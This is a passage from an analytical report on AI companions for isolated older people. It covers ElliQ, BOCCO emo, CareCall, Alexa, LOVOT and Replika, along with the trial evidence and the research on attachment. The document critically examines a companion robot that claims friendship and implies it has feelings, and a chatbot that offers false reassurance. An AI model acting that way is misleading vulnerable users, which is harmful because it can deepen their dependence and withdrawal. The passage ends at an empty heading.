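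The company has done little to clarify this. Intuition Robotics' *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program On Older New Yorkers* (2024) repeats the "95% reduction" and explains what it means "exactly" by saying that people used ElliQ more than 30 times a day. That measures use, which could be high even among people who were as lonely as ever.

The New York figure came from 107 people who had had ElliQ for at least 30 days, according to Broadbent and colleagues, so about 102 of them gave a favourable answer. Their paper is an early account written partly by company staff, including Skuler. It mentions no control group and calls for randomized trials. It also explains that the developers had ElliQ itself ask users the survey questions, so a person who had grown fond of the robot but didn't think it had helped would have had to tell it so.

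Some users' loneliness may have been easing anyway, as it may have been in the COSMIC pilot. Elicati got ElliQ about six months after her husband died in November 2022. She wonders whether she "could have made it" without it, and it may well have helped her a great deal. But even without a robot, many widows feel somewhat better a year after the death than they did in the first months.

The same paper reports a wider survey of 15 programmes in the United States and Canada, with less striking results. Of 278 users approached, 173 replied, and 80% of those, about 138 people, agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them. If none of the people who didn't reply felt the same, the share would drop to about half. The true figure is probably between the two, since people who didn't reply had also used the robot on fewer days. Both surveys covered only people with at least 30 days'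 use, so they left out anyone who sent ElliQ back in the first fortnight.

Some of the difference between 80% and 95% may come from whether the researchers counted mild agreement. In the wider survey, 74% of respondents said their quality of life was "better" or "very much better", and including "somewhat better" raises this to 90%. The New York figure for loneliness may also include mild agreement, but the paper doesn't say whether it does.

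NYSOFA could have collected better evidence quite cheaply. According to WAMC, the Dutchess County assessment already asks people how often they think nobody knows them well and how often they feel they are no longer close to others. Both questions come from the UCLA scale. If case managers had asked the whole set again six months later, the agency would know how far scores had fallen. Asking people without a robot the same questions would have provided a comparison.

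Independent researchers have been slow to study ElliQ. The Sealy Center on Aging's *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026) announced that the University of Texas Medical Branch was recruiting people aged 65 and over to use the robot at home for about eight weeks. Melissa Morrow, who leads the study, wants to learn what people find useful and what doesn't suit them, and says that if ElliQ doesn't fit into someone's life, "that is a finding too." The study should produce franker accounts than the company's survey, but the announcement mentions no control group. For now, the better evidence on whether machines can reduce loneliness comes from controlled trials of other devices, including a home robot in Tokyo and a telephone chatbot in South Korea.

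### Thirty-seven seconds at a time

Active users in New York interact with ElliQ about 37 times a day for a total of roughly 23 minutes, according to Hoodline. The average interaction therefore lasts about 37 seconds, with one about every 26 minutes over a 16-hour day.

Half a minute is enough for a greeting, a joke or a reminder to drink water, but not for a long talk about a dead husband. The average may include some longer conversations. If 36 of the interactions took 20 seconds each, the remaining one could have lasted 11 minutes. Still, most exchanges must be short, and the robot is probably more like a housemate who makes passing remarks than a friend who visits. People who live alone often miss this sort of company, and few visiting services can provide it. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, reports that companionship accounted for half of the use in the pilot and health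 and wellness for about a quarter.

Part of the benefit may not depend on conversation, in which case counting minutes of interaction would miss it. Marie Defrancesco, whom Fry also interviewed, was 82 and homebound because of leg problems. She had friends in her housing complex and regular visits from a health worker, yet she had cried every night since her sister died. ElliQ leads her through breathing exercises at bedtime. If she wakes later, she can see its light, which she said makes her "feel safe."

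The short total of 23 minutes a day also limits how much human contact ElliQ could directly replace. Even if all of that time came out of phone calls, people would lose one moderately long call a day, though that would matter to someone who has only one. It would be more serious if ElliQ made people want other company less, so that they stayed home for whole evenings.

### Bingo night and a Facebook group

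Martha Lipham, a wheelchair user in a housing complex for older people in Elmira, had enjoyed bingo night there. But she preferred ElliQ to the other players, so one Thursday she skipped bingo to stay in and chat with the robot. She told WAMC that she would rather be in her apartment with it than out in "that bad world". Lipham chose to substitute the robot for human company, since the bingo was in her own building and she had been going. Missing one evening does little harm, but she could skip bingo every week for the same reason.

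Rosemary Uzzo, of Westchester, already kept up with friends and colleagues. Through ElliQ, she found a Facebook group of other owners and hoped to organise gatherings with them. She was less impressed with the robot itself, which she found lacking in facts and history. Divelbiss has also met new people since she got ElliQ, though AARP doesn't explain how. In the developers' survey, 80% of respondents felt less lonely with the robot around, but only 56% agreed that it helped them connect with others, so some evidently felt less lonely without getting closer to anyone.

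Julianne Holt-Lunstad, a psychologist who studies social connection, told Fortune that it is unclear whether AI meets a need or is "just dampening the signal". On this view, loneliness works rather like hunger, prompting people to look for company. If ElliQ weakens that prompt, Lipham loses a reason to go downstairs, where she could find company. Defrancesco, awake at three in the morning, had nobody to go to, so her loneliness was only painful. The same person may have company available at some times of day and not at others, so an assistant that knew when bingo started could encourage her to go and keep her company afterwards.

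Case managers face an awkward choice about who should get ElliQ. Broadbent and colleagues found that it best suits people who live alone and don't think of themselves as socially active. But Allison Marziliano, who researches loneliness in older adults, told WAMC that the lonelier people are, the less they tend to want to talk to others, and that a non-human companion could set an extremely lonely person back. If both are right, some of the people most likely to enjoy the robot are also among the most likely to withdraw with it. Case managers would probably catch this better by visiting after a month or two and asking what the person has stopped doing than by screening more strictly.

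Neither the agency's announcement nor the developers' paper gives the number of people who returned the robot. That number would be useful, especially along with their reasons, because people probably have strong reactions, good or bad, to a device that talks unprompted in their home.

### Does ElliQ deceive people?

In *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher, and Linda Sparrow argued that it is unethical to replace older people's social contact with robot imitations. A robot doesn't care about anyone, so an old woman who feels loved by one is mistaken. The Sparrows think people want to be loved, not just to believe that they are, so on their view a robot that makes her happier has also misled her more.

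Skuler replies that ElliQ doesn't mislead anyone. The company gave it no human face, and it regularly reminds people that it is a machine. If a user says "I love you", for example, it might answer, "Thank you, that makes my processor overheat." That answer identifies ElliQ as a machine, but it also implies that the user's words affected it. Skuler told WAMC that the robot makes clear it is "not your friend". But Elicati recalls it telling her, "I think we're friends now", and asking whether it could call her Peanut.

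A better defence is that people can enjoy a pretence without believing it, and Elicati doesn't sound deceived. She watches a soap opera every day and presumably knows that the characters don't exist. She calls ElliQ "the closest thing to a human" she could have at home, which suggests that she knows what it is, and she avoids telling it anything too personal because she doesn't quite trust a listening device.

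Lipham wonders whether ElliQ has feelings and is fairly sure that it loves her back. Her belief could affect what she does, even if the comfort it brings is real and correcting her would be unkind. If she thinks the robot would miss her, she has another, false reason to skip bingo. An assistant can avoid encouraging such beliefs without lecturing her. It can stop claiming to be a friend, and when she asks whether it loves her, it can say plainly that it has no feelings she could hurt by going out. An honest answer offers less protection to someone with dementia, who may forget it by the afternoon, and this supports Dutchess County's decision to exclude people with dementia.

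### Does it excuse neglect?

The Sparrows also argued that pressure to save money would lead care providers to employ fewer people, even if robots only did chores. Older people would then lose the human contact that comes with being washed or having the floor swept. This objection would stand even if every user fully understood what ElliQ was.

Asked why the state doesn't just use humans, Olsen told Fry that he can't snap his fingers "and make somebody show up". He insists that ElliQ adds to human help and doesn't replace it. Care workers are scarce, partly because their median wage in 2023 was only $15.43 an hour. But the state helps to pay them, so it has some influence over how many are available.

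ElliQ is not especially cheap compared with a care worker's time. The Star puts the programme's cost at about $700,000 a year, or roughly $780 for each of 900 robots. At the median wage, $780 would pay a care worker for about 50 hours, or nearly an hour a week, before travel and other overheads. NYSOFA could ask people which they would prefer, since some would choose the weekly hour and others a robot that says good morning every day.

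State budgets show no obvious sign that New York is replacing people with robots. *Testimony of Greg Olsen* (Olsen, 2025) lists a proposed $45 million for unmet needs and $2.9 million for a group of projects that includes work on isolation and stipends for volunteers. AARP New York's *Testimony before the Joint Legislative Budget Committee Human Services Hearing* (2026) reports that the governor's next budget renewed $35 million in extra funding for home and community services. ElliQ costs about 2% of that amount. But AARP says the money falls short of demand and asks for more to reduce waiting lists. The number of New Yorkers over 65 has grown by almost 30% in a decade, so visits per person could fall even while total spending rises.

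Evidence that a provider is substituting the robot for human help would have to come from individual cases. A case manager might close a request for a visitor once the robot arrives, or move the person down the waiting list because she now has company. Lipham got ElliQ through a volunteer who drops in to chat with her. If the volunteer came less often because Lipham seemed happy, she would lose visits even though nobody had cut a budget. Researchers would need to compare visits and care hours before and after the robot arrives, and do the same for similar people who didn't get one, since hours might be falling for everybody.

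The waiting lists offer a fair way to compare people who have ElliQ with people who don't. ElliQ's *Check your eligibility now* explains that applicants join a list when a partner programme is full. NYSOFA could assign the next hundred robots by lottery, leave the other applicants on the list for six months, and count visits, calls and care hours in both groups. It would also need to ask both groups how lonely they are, preferably without using ElliQ to ask the questions.

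## A home robot in Tokyo and a telephone chatbot in South Korea

Researchers in Tokyo have already tested a different robot using the kind of lottery that NYSOFA could use for ElliQ. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, randomly assigned 73 lonely older people to spend four weeks with or without BOCCO emo, a small talking robot. Loneliness fell further among those who had it, but human operators wrote the robot's replies, which makes the trial weaker evidence for AI. CareCall, a chatbot that telephones isolated people in South Korea, composes its own replies, but the evidence on it is less rigorous.

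### The BOCCO emo trial

The participants were at least 65, lived alone in or near Tokyo and scored 6 or more on a three-item loneliness scale that runs from 3 to 12. They averaged 82 years old, and 94% were women. The researchers excluded anyone with a physical or cognitive impairment, so few if any were homebound. Thirty-six people received the robot and 37 did not. Five dropped out, leaving 34 in each group.

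When a participant spoke to the robot, it sent the message to a trained operator, who wrote a sympathetic reply for the robot to read aloud. Operators worked in shifts, day and night. Relatives could also type messages on a smartphone for the robot to speak. Software supplied only fixed material, such as morning greetings, quizzes and reminders to take medicine. Participants averaged 5.5 exchanges a day, ranging from 1 to 18.

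In the table below, the last column subtracts the control group's change from the robot group's change.

| Outcome (range of scores) | Robot group | Control group | Difference in change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (20 to 80) | 41.2 → 37.4 | 39.3 → 38.9 | −3.1 (−5.9 to −0.4) |
| Well-being (0 to 25) | 14.5 → 16.6 | 14.6 → 14.9 | +1.9 (0.1 to 3.7) |
| Depression (0 to 24) | 16.6 → 14.6 | 16.6 → 15.9 | −1.3 (−3.3 to 0.7) |
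| Self-rated health (1 to 4) | 2.5 → 2.6 | 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.0 (−0.3 to 0.3) |
| Frequency of laughter (1 to 8) | 5.3 → 5.8 | 5.2 → 5.2 | +0.5 (−0.2 to 1.1) |
| Confidence in managing one's health (8 to 40) | 25.1 → 25.2 | 26.3 → 26.4 | 0.0 (−2.6 to 2.5) |
| Contacts with other people per month | 36.6 → 36.8 | 37.3 → 37.4 | +0.1 (−7.6 to 7.8) |
| Trust in people generally (1 to 7) | 4.7 → 4.6 | 4.9 → 4.8 | +0.1 (−0.4 to 0.6) |

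Loneliness in the robot group fell by 3.7 points, almost the same as in the COSMIC pilot. Unlike the pilot, this trial had a control group, whose loneliness fell by 0.6 points, so about 3.1 points can be attributed to the robot service. Dividing that by the pooled standard deviation at the start, about 11.2, gives an effect size of 0.28, which is small. Murayama and Takase had planned their trial around a difference of 7 points, the result of an earlier trial of Paro, a robotic seal, in rest homes and hospitals. The upper end of their confidence interval was 5.9, so BOCCO emo probably doesn't help that much. They suggest that Japanese people may play down their loneliness, or that robots may do more good in care homes. The seal trial may also have overestimated the benefit, as small trials often do.

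The improvement in well-being barely reached statistical significance and was one of seven secondary outcomes, so it could easily be a fluke. Participants also knew whether they had a robot, so the usual bias in self-reports applies here too, especially because staff from SECOM, one of the companies behind the service, handed out the questionnaires.

Both groups reported about 37 contacts a month with friends, neighbours and relatives, so they were lonely but not especially isolated. The robot doesn't seem to have displaced any of that contact, but the interval includes a loss or gain of nearly two contacts a week. The questionnaire asked about meetings and telephone calls, and counted email and fax as calls, so a grandchild's message through the robot may not have counted.

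### Which part of the service helped?

After the four weeks, people in the robot group wrote comments about the robot on their questionnaires. The researchers divided these into 42 remarks: 17 about emotional support, 11 about mental stimulation, 9 about daily routine and 5 about contact with other people. A 77-year-old who had recently lost her husband found the daily conversations encouraging. An 84-year-old man liked how regular greetings gave his day a rhythm. An 89-year-old woman was happy to talk with her daughter and grandchildren through the robot, and another participant showed it to friends, who then had something new to talk about.

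Any of these features could have reduced loneliness. Murayama and Takase did not analyse the messages, to protect privacy, so it isn't possible to tell how many came from relatives. They expect similar results from fully automatic robots, because users of such robots describe similar experiences. However, they also report that the replies felt more authentic to participants because people had written them. One woman of 90, whose robot read out these human-written replies, thought robots could be mechanical but found that "the conversation with BOCCO was similar to interpersonal communication".

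A current language model could write equally sympathetic replies, and faster. That might be enough for someone who mainly wants a sensible answer at bedtime, but someone who is touched that another person took the trouble to reply may care much less for the same words from software. On the other hand, the operators changed with the shifts, so participants had little chance to get to know any of them. Only the robot stayed the same, and some of the comfort may have come from having it in the room.

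Another trial could separate these effects by placing the same robot in three groups of homes. Operators would write the replies in the first group, a language model would write them in the second, and the robots in the third would only give greetings and reminders. Half the families in each group would be able to send messages. The researchers would have to tell participants who or what was replying, since that knowledge may be part of the effect.

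### Telephone calls from students

People can also provide company by telephone. In the summer of 2020, Kahlon, Aksan and colleagues recruited 240 clients of a Texas charity that delivers meals to people's homes (*Effect of Layperson-Delivered, Empathy-Focused Program of Telephone Calls on Loneliness*, 2021). Their average age was about 69, more than half lived alone, and all had at least one chronic illness. Half received calls for four weeks, and the rest received none.

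The 16 callers were aged 17 to 23, and nearly all were students. They received an hour of training in conversation and had no script. Their job was to listen and ask about whatever the other person brought up. Each caller phoned six to nine people on five days in the first week, then two to five times a week, as each person preferred. Most people (58%) chose to stay at five calls a week. The calls were meant to last less than ten minutes, but some ran longer.

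On the three-item UCLA scale (scored from 3 to 9), average loneliness fell from 6.5 to 5.2 among people who received calls and from 6.5 to 6.3 among those who didn't. The difference at the end was 1.1 points (95% interval 0.5 to 1.7), or 0.48 standard deviations. Depression and anxiety also eased. The share of people with at least mild anxiety fell from 50% to 36% in the call group and barely changed in the other. A second loneliness questionnaire, the De Jong scale, showed no significant difference. Kahlon and colleagues think this is because its questions are more about what people think of their relationships and less about how they feel.

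Thirteen people left the call group or could not be reached at the end, compared with one in the control group. Seven of the thirteen gave up after a day or two of calls. But the programme was cheap. The callers received $200 each, or about $27 per person called, before the cost of staff and the telephone system.

Later evidence on human callers is mostly favourable. In *Reducing Loneliness and Social Isolation Through the HELPeN Telephone-Call Program*, a randomized trial in Spain, calls from nursing students reduced loneliness and depressive symptoms, with moderate to large effects. Bergsträsser and colleagues found three studies of volunteer calls. Loneliness fell in two of them and did not change in the third.

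The students' 0.48 is higher than BOCCO emo's 0.28, but that doesn't show that the students did better than the robot. The Texans were living through the first summer of the pandemic, when a friendly call may have helped more than usual. They also answered a shorter questionnaire and did not have to be lonely to take part. Besides, both services relied on people to reply.

For a fair comparison, researchers would have to randomly assign people from one waiting list to calls from a student, calls from an AI or no calls. The student and the AI would call equally often and for equally long. Another group could receive brief, routine check-ins, because Kahlon and colleagues could not tell whether people benefited from being listened to or simply from being called. Someone who did not know each person's group would collect the answers, as in the Texas trial, and collect them again some months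 after the calls stopped. The researchers would also count everyone's other visits and calls.

A student's call is itself human contact, which an AI caller would not provide even if it reduced loneliness just as much. The Texas callers also passed on 34 concerns about things like safety, food and money to the charity, whose staff followed them up. An AI caller could flag the same concerns, but somebody would still need to deal with them. The students' calls did not, however, bring people closer to their own families and friends, as scores on a questionnaire about social networks showed no significant change.

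### Echo devices with and without screens

An assistant can instead connect people to family and friends they already have. Jones, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Loneliness and Improving Social Support among Older Adults*, gave Amazon Echo devices to 34 people aged 50 to 98 who lived alone in American independent-living facilities. Eighteen received the Echo Dot, a speaker, and 16 received the Echo Show, which also has a screen. For 12 weeks they were to spend at least half an hour a day on a list of activities with Alexa, the devices' voice assistant, including greetings, riddles, music, meditation and calls to people they knew.

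Average loneliness fell from 1.85 to 1.65 per item, equivalent to a fall from 37 to 33 on the full 20-item scale. The median fall was 9 points for people with a screen and 3 for those without. Jones and colleagues explain the gap mainly with a theory that people learn more from pictures and sound together. That may be true of lessons, but a simpler explanation, which they also mention, is that people with a screen can see the faces of those they call.

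Bennett describes one participant, called Richard in the article, who used his Echo to video-call a niece he had not seen for a long time. She answered from her combine harvester in a field, and Valerie Jones, who led the study, recalls that "his face lit up". A joke from Alexa might have amused him, but it would have left him just as isolated. The call Alexa placed gave him time with his niece and perhaps gave her a reason to ring back.

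The study can't confirm that video calls made the difference. Its logs recorded every command, including requests for calls, but the paper doesn't report how many calls each group made. Everyone in the same facility received the same model, so the people with screens may have lived in friendlier facilities. The study also had no group without a device, and communities had just relaxed their COVID-19 restrictions, so loneliness might have been falling anyway.

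### Mixed results from other robots

Every study of AI or robots in the review by Bergsträsser and colleagues reported a benefit, but none was a randomized trial, most were small, and researchers may not have published their failures. The novelty of the devices may also explain some of the benefit.

A later review, *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (Zhang and Qin, 2026), covers publications up to 2026 and reports more mixed results. In a two-month study of 60 people living alone, loneliness, isolation and depression improved more in the half who received an AI care robot. Loneliness fell slightly among some users of another robot, Hyodol, but the change was not statistically significant. Fifteen older people in Singapore felt less lonely after repeated sessions with LOVOT, a companion robot, but that study had no control group.

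Improving a robot's conversation may not make it better company. In one project, engineers refined a companion robot that used OpenAI's GPT-4o language model so that it replied faster and sounded more natural. Users found it easier to use but rated its companionship about the same. Some older people who tried an earlier version in London and Osaka worried that such robots might replace human contact. Zhang and Qin also cite interviews with 18 older people in China whose children had left home. Some of these parents used chatbots to help them get back in touch with others.

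All of this evidence covers short periods. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, a 2026 analysis, combined eight studies with 611 participants. No study lasted longer than 12 weeks, and some tested memory and attention training programs rather than companions.

### How CareCall works

CareCall has been running for much longer. Naver, a South Korean internet company, built it on its own language model, and the first municipality began using it in November 2021. South Korea had passed a law on preventing "lonely deaths", and local governments wanted to monitor people at risk. Most users live alone on low incomes, and some are only in their forties. By March 2025, 140 institutions were using CareCall for about 30,000 people, according to *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression* (Kang, Lee and colleagues,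 2025).

The chatbot typically calls once a week and asks about meals, sleep, health, exercise and going out. In most municipalities, officials monitor the recordings and get in touch if somebody mentions skipping meals, sleeping badly or feeling ill, or stops answering.

At first, CareCall kept no memory of earlier calls. It asked one woman whether she exercised regularly, some weeks after she had told it about her bad legs. She sighed and replied that she couldn't even walk. Naver added a long-term memory in the second half of 2022. After each call, a language model now writes short notes on anything the person has mentioned about five topics: health, meals, sleep, pets and places they visit. The software adds these notes to the earlier ones and deletes any that are out of date, such as a note about clinic visits once the treatment has ended. On the next call, the chatbot may use the notes,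 for instance by asking "How is your leg feeling?"

### What the memory changed

*Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure* (Jo, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) draws on 1,252 calls and interviews with nine users. It compares the first ten weeks of calls for 66 people whose CareCall had a memory and 81 who had used the older version. The table shows how often, per 100 calls, users mentioned each kind of detail or thanked the chatbot.

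| | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Details of health problems | 59 | 27 |
| Details of treatment | 32 | 13 |
| Details of meals | 18 | 4 |
| Details of physical activity | 12 | 22 |
| Appreciation | 88 | 50 |

People told CareCall more about their health when it remembered what they had said before. One man complained on the fourth call that he was talking to an answering machine. On the sixth, CareCall asked about his bad back, and by the ninth he was telling it about his psychiatric medication. But each call ends after at most 15 exchanges, so the extra talk about illness left less time to talk about walks and exercise. Naver prioritized health when it trained the model to use its memory. If it had prioritized friends or outings instead, people might have talked more about those.

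Memory may not explain all of the difference between the two groups. They lived in different municipalities and used CareCall in different months, and Naver had also trained the newer version on extra example conversations. Jo and colleagues left 27 people out of the memory group because the chatbot had never referred to an earlier conversation with them. This probably removed some of the quietest users from that group only, since the chatbot has less to remember about people who say little.

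Several of the nine people interviewed were moved that CareCall remembered them. It had asked an 81-year-old woman about her toothache, and she said it "feels more caring than human beings" because even your family can't remember everything. A 76-year-old man with few people around him sometimes stays home for the call on Tuesday afternoons even when he has errands to run. The call evidently matters to him, but errands are also a way to meet people, so an assistant that is told this should offer to call at another time.

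### Chronic illness and privacy

CareCall's memory caused trouble when a health problem was not going to get better. An 86-year-old woman told CareCall that her back hurt as usual and that she was still seeing the doctor. It replied that she would be "feeling better in no time". She disagreed, but it kept asking about her back in later calls, and she kept answering that she was too old to recover. Another woman had lost most of her teeth, and CareCall asked about them as if the problem were temporary.

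A friend would soon learn to ask a different question. Jo and colleagues suggest asking how the pain affects a person's day and what helps with it. Officials who know the person could also record in the software which conditions are permanent, or which subjects to avoid. One 61-year-old man would have preferred CareCall to forget his illnesses entirely, because he saw no point in being reminded of them.

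Other users disliked how much CareCall asked about them. A 65-year-old man mentioned that he was picking up medicine, and the chatbot asked what kind. He takes it for high blood pressure, but he found the question too personal and now usually says that he is doing all right. He had agreed to data collection when he signed up, but hearing the chatbot ask for details made him more aware of it.

Kang and colleagues, whose team included Naver staff, state that CareCall's memory does not hold medical diagnoses. But in the calls from 2022, CareCall reminded one woman that she had asthma and another that she had an arrhythmia. Naver's privacy rules may have changed since then. A user who learns that officials can hear the recordings may care more about who is listening than about what the memory holds.

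### Results from 2025

Kang and colleagues tested CareCall with 80 people in Seoul who had dementia and lived at home, about three-quarters of them alone. It called them twice a week for 31 weeks. Their median score on a 15-point depression scale fell from 8.5 to 6, and their median memory score rose from 3 to 4 out of 10. The 63 calls lasted about a minute and a half each, or roughly an hour and a half in seven months, which seems very little conversation to improve anyone's memory. There was no control group, so the participants may have improved for other reasons, such as having taken the test before. The researchers did not measure loneliness.

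*Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community*, a small South Korean study, combined a smart speaker with automated check-in calls. Older people's depression and anxiety improved, but there was again no control group. The study's main aim was to reduce the burden on their carers, which barely changed. Carers did become less likely to feel that they were the only person the older person could depend on. That could relieve exhausted carers, but it could also lead them to visit less often.

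### When an official rings back

CareCall's conversations may matter less than what officials do in response to them. Kahlon and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which weekly check-in calls from people had no effect, and a weekly minute and a half with a chatbot doesn't sound more likely to cure loneliness. But officials can use the calls to decide whom to ring. The largest of the four municipalities in the 2024 study had 843 users. If all of them answered, an official could listen to a week's calls in about 20 hours, whereas ringing each user for ten minutes would take 140.

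Officials could use the time they save to visit the people who most need it. In her tenth call, one woman told CareCall that she needed a new knee joint but couldn't afford the operation. An official might know of a fund that would pay for it. Jo and colleagues don't report whether anyone followed this up, or how often officials contacted users. This information would show whether CareCall leads to more human contact or gives local governments a reason to stop calling people themselves.

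The system also depends on users answering frankly. If the man with high blood pressure keeps telling CareCall that he is all right because he finds its questions intrusive, the official who checks his calls will have no reason to ring him.

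## Attachment to objects and the loss of Replika companions

The man who puts off errands to be home for CareCall's weekly call may just enjoy the chat, or he may have become attached to the chatbot. Psychologists use "attachment" to mean more than liking something or using it often. Attachment isn't harmful in itself, but it makes people dependent on whoever controls the thing they are attached to, as users of the companion app Replika discovered in February 2023.

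### Four signs of attachment

Psychologists developed attachment theory to explain the bond between babies and the people who look after them, and later extended it to adults. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, lists four established signs. A widow who is attached to her sister might show them in these ways:

- She seeks closeness, and likes to hear her sister's voice every day.
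- Separation distresses her, so she sleeps badly while her sister is in hospital.
- She turns to her sister for comfort, and rings her first after a frightening scan.
- She uses her sister as a base for exploring. Knowing she can ring her afterwards, she dares to join a choir full of strangers.

Most adults have several attachment bonds. *Attachment Theory Expanded* (Mikulincer and Shaver, 2023) describes networks that come to include friends, spouses, teachers and therapists, and sometimes pets.

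De Freitas argues that people show all four signs with AI companions. A team led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo is more cautious. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the team reviewed 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that people form meaningful bonds with them, but that the studies do not show true attachment or addiction. The team thinks researchers often confuse attachment with companionship or anthropomorphism. Their review isn't exhaustive, and the records of their original search did not survive.

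Their caution still seems justified, because De Freitas's evidence for the four signs of attachment comes from different groups of people. The evidence for closeness comes partly from interviews with 14 Replika users, for distress from Reddit posts, for comfort largely from experiments on loneliness, and for exploring partly from a study of college students. It therefore doesn't show how many users have all four signs at once.

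### Keepsakes and runaway alarm clocks

People also become attached to things that can't talk. *Attachment to objects as compensation for close others' perceived unreliability* (Keefer, Landau and colleagues, 2012) tested in three experiments whether people turn to their belongings when other people seem unreliable. In the first, some participants wrote about three recent times when someone close had let them down, while others wrote about being let down by a stranger or by themselves. Only those who wrote about someone close reported a stronger attachment to their belongings (Scientific American, *Why We Become So Attached to Our Belongings*).

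The second experiment looked at the reason for the increase. It was associated with worry about whether close people would be there when needed, but not with a wish to avoid depending on anyone. In the third, the researchers took away an object participants valued. Those who had been thinking about uncertainty in their relationships were more anxious without it and more eager to get it back. This was true regardless of how useful the object was for keeping up relationships, so they didn't simply want it as a way to reach their friends.

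Later studies mostly extend these results rather than repeat them. In Keefer's dissertation, *The Use of Material Objects as a Secure Base*, a threat made people less willing to explore unless they had been prompted to think about a valued object. Keefer and Rothschild (2021), in *Attachment Anxiety Mitigates the Well-Being Costs of Object Attachment*, studied two groups of about 400 people each. People who were more attached to objects generally had poorer well-being, but this link disappeared, and sometimes reversed, among those who felt insecure about other people. Individuals also tended to feel better at times when they were more attached to objects. Keefer carried out all this work, once with a co-author of the original experiments, so an independent replication would be valuable.

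Lonely people are also more inclined to see a mind in a machine. Epley and colleagues showed this in three studies in *Creating Social Connection Through Inferential Reproduction* (2008). In one, participants who scored as lonelier on a questionnaire attributed more human traits to gadgets such as Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that runs away to make its owner get up. In the others, the researchers used film clips and other cues to make people feel lonely. According to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, these participants were more likely to describe animals as sympathetic and considerate, and to believe in ghosts and angels. Further tests suggested that a bad mood alone did not explain the results.

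Jennifer Bartz of McGill University later led a follow-up study, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism*, in which thinking about loved ones reduced the tendency to anthropomorphize. If this also happens outside the laboratory, a widow who has just spoken to her sister may see her talking robot as a little less like a person.

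A sad film only weakly reproduces the isolation of six months at Concordia or ten years in a cell, but both lines of research suggest that isolated people will become attached to assistants more readily than people with plenty of reliable company. Exhausted explorers have sensed a companion when nothing was there, so some isolated people will probably sense one in a machine that answers them.

### How a companion differs from a keepsake or a pet

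A widow may take comfort in her dead husband's watch, but it can't ask how she is. The table gives part of De Freitas's comparison of several things people become attached to. "Yes" means he considers the feature at least partly typical.

| Feature | Object | Pet | Human | AI companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the person | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seems to understand feelings | No | No | Yes | Yes |
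| Available on demand | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seems to have an inner life | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tends to affirm what the person feels | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unlikely to criticise or reject | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prompts the person to give care | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AI companions have all seven features, so De Freitas calls them "hyper attachment objects" and expects them to produce unusually strong bonds. A houseplant, which he doesn't include, would fall somewhere between an object and a pet, since it needs care but can't converse.

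The comparison is De Freitas's own classification, not a measurement. Having more of these features need not make a bond stronger, since people love their children even though children are often unavailable and quite critical. Some of the features may also be drawbacks, such as constant affirmation for a technician who has quarrelled with a colleague.

The comparison also leaves out who can change the object of attachment, which matters a great deal to isolated people. Companies can replace an AI companion's personality overnight, and they have done so. No one can alter the widow's watch overnight or replace a dog's personality, although a dog does change as it ages.

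Some evidence suggests that companions produce closer bonds than general assistants. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 101 Replika users, who felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a family member. In a similar study, ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. However, the Replika users came from Reddit forums about the app, and they felt about as close to their colleagues as to apps and brands. They may have had little human company to compare Replika with.

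### Five women and a robot that needed looking after

In *Improving the Social Well-Being of Single Older Adults* (2024), Tan, Lou and colleagues lent LOVOT, a small wheeled robot from Japan, to five women in Singapore for a week each. The women were aged 66 to 72 and lived alone in flats above an activity centre for older people. LOVOT coos, blinks, flaps its arms and follows people around, but it can't hold a conversation.

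All five women looked after the LOVOT robot like a child or grandchild. A 72-year-old widow called herself "nenek", the Malay word for grandmother. She sat with it in the living room so it wouldn't feel lonely, and felt bad about leaving it when she went out. Another woman shut the bathroom door to keep it away from the damp. A woman who had never married put it on its charger regularly and sang to it.

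Much of the women's enjoyment therefore came from giving care, although companies mostly sell such robots as something that cares for their owners. LOVOT gave them something to look after with little work, and they said they preferred it to a pet because it needed no feeding, cleaning or vet. One liked being able to switch it off when she was busy.

The study is small even for this field. The researchers interviewed participants for 15 to 25 minutes, did not measure loneliness and had no comparison group. A week is also short enough that the robot could still have been a novelty. Two of the women were still looking after grandchildren, so they already had somebody to care for. The widow's guilt about leaving LOVOT deserves more attention than the researchers gave it. It probably did no harm in a week, but after a year it could be a reason to stay at home.

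### What happened when Replika changed

Replika gives each user a single companion, and roughly half of its users treat theirs as a romantic partner. Until February 2023, subscribers could engage in erotic role play with it. On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italians' data because the app could expose children to sexual content. Luka removed the feature worldwide without warning its users, and companions that had flirted the day before now replied "let's change the subject".

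Users described rejection and heartbreak on Reddit, where moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. After the change, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts did not rise in the same way in February 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general can explain the increase. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, though they made up less than 1% of the total.

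Software sorted the posts by emotion, but it made a fair number of mistakes. Two of the researchers read 100 posts it had labelled sad and found that 65 expressed sadness and 40 linked it to the total loss of the companion. Some people were grieving, but others were probably annoyed about paying for something they no longer had, since mentions of refunds rose from 3 to 321.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied Replika users' Reddit posts from a year before they first posted in a Replika forum to a year after. Compared with similar people who did not use companions, these users came to use more language about grief, loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The period includes the February 2023 change, which may account for some of the grief.

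### The same reaction to GPT-5

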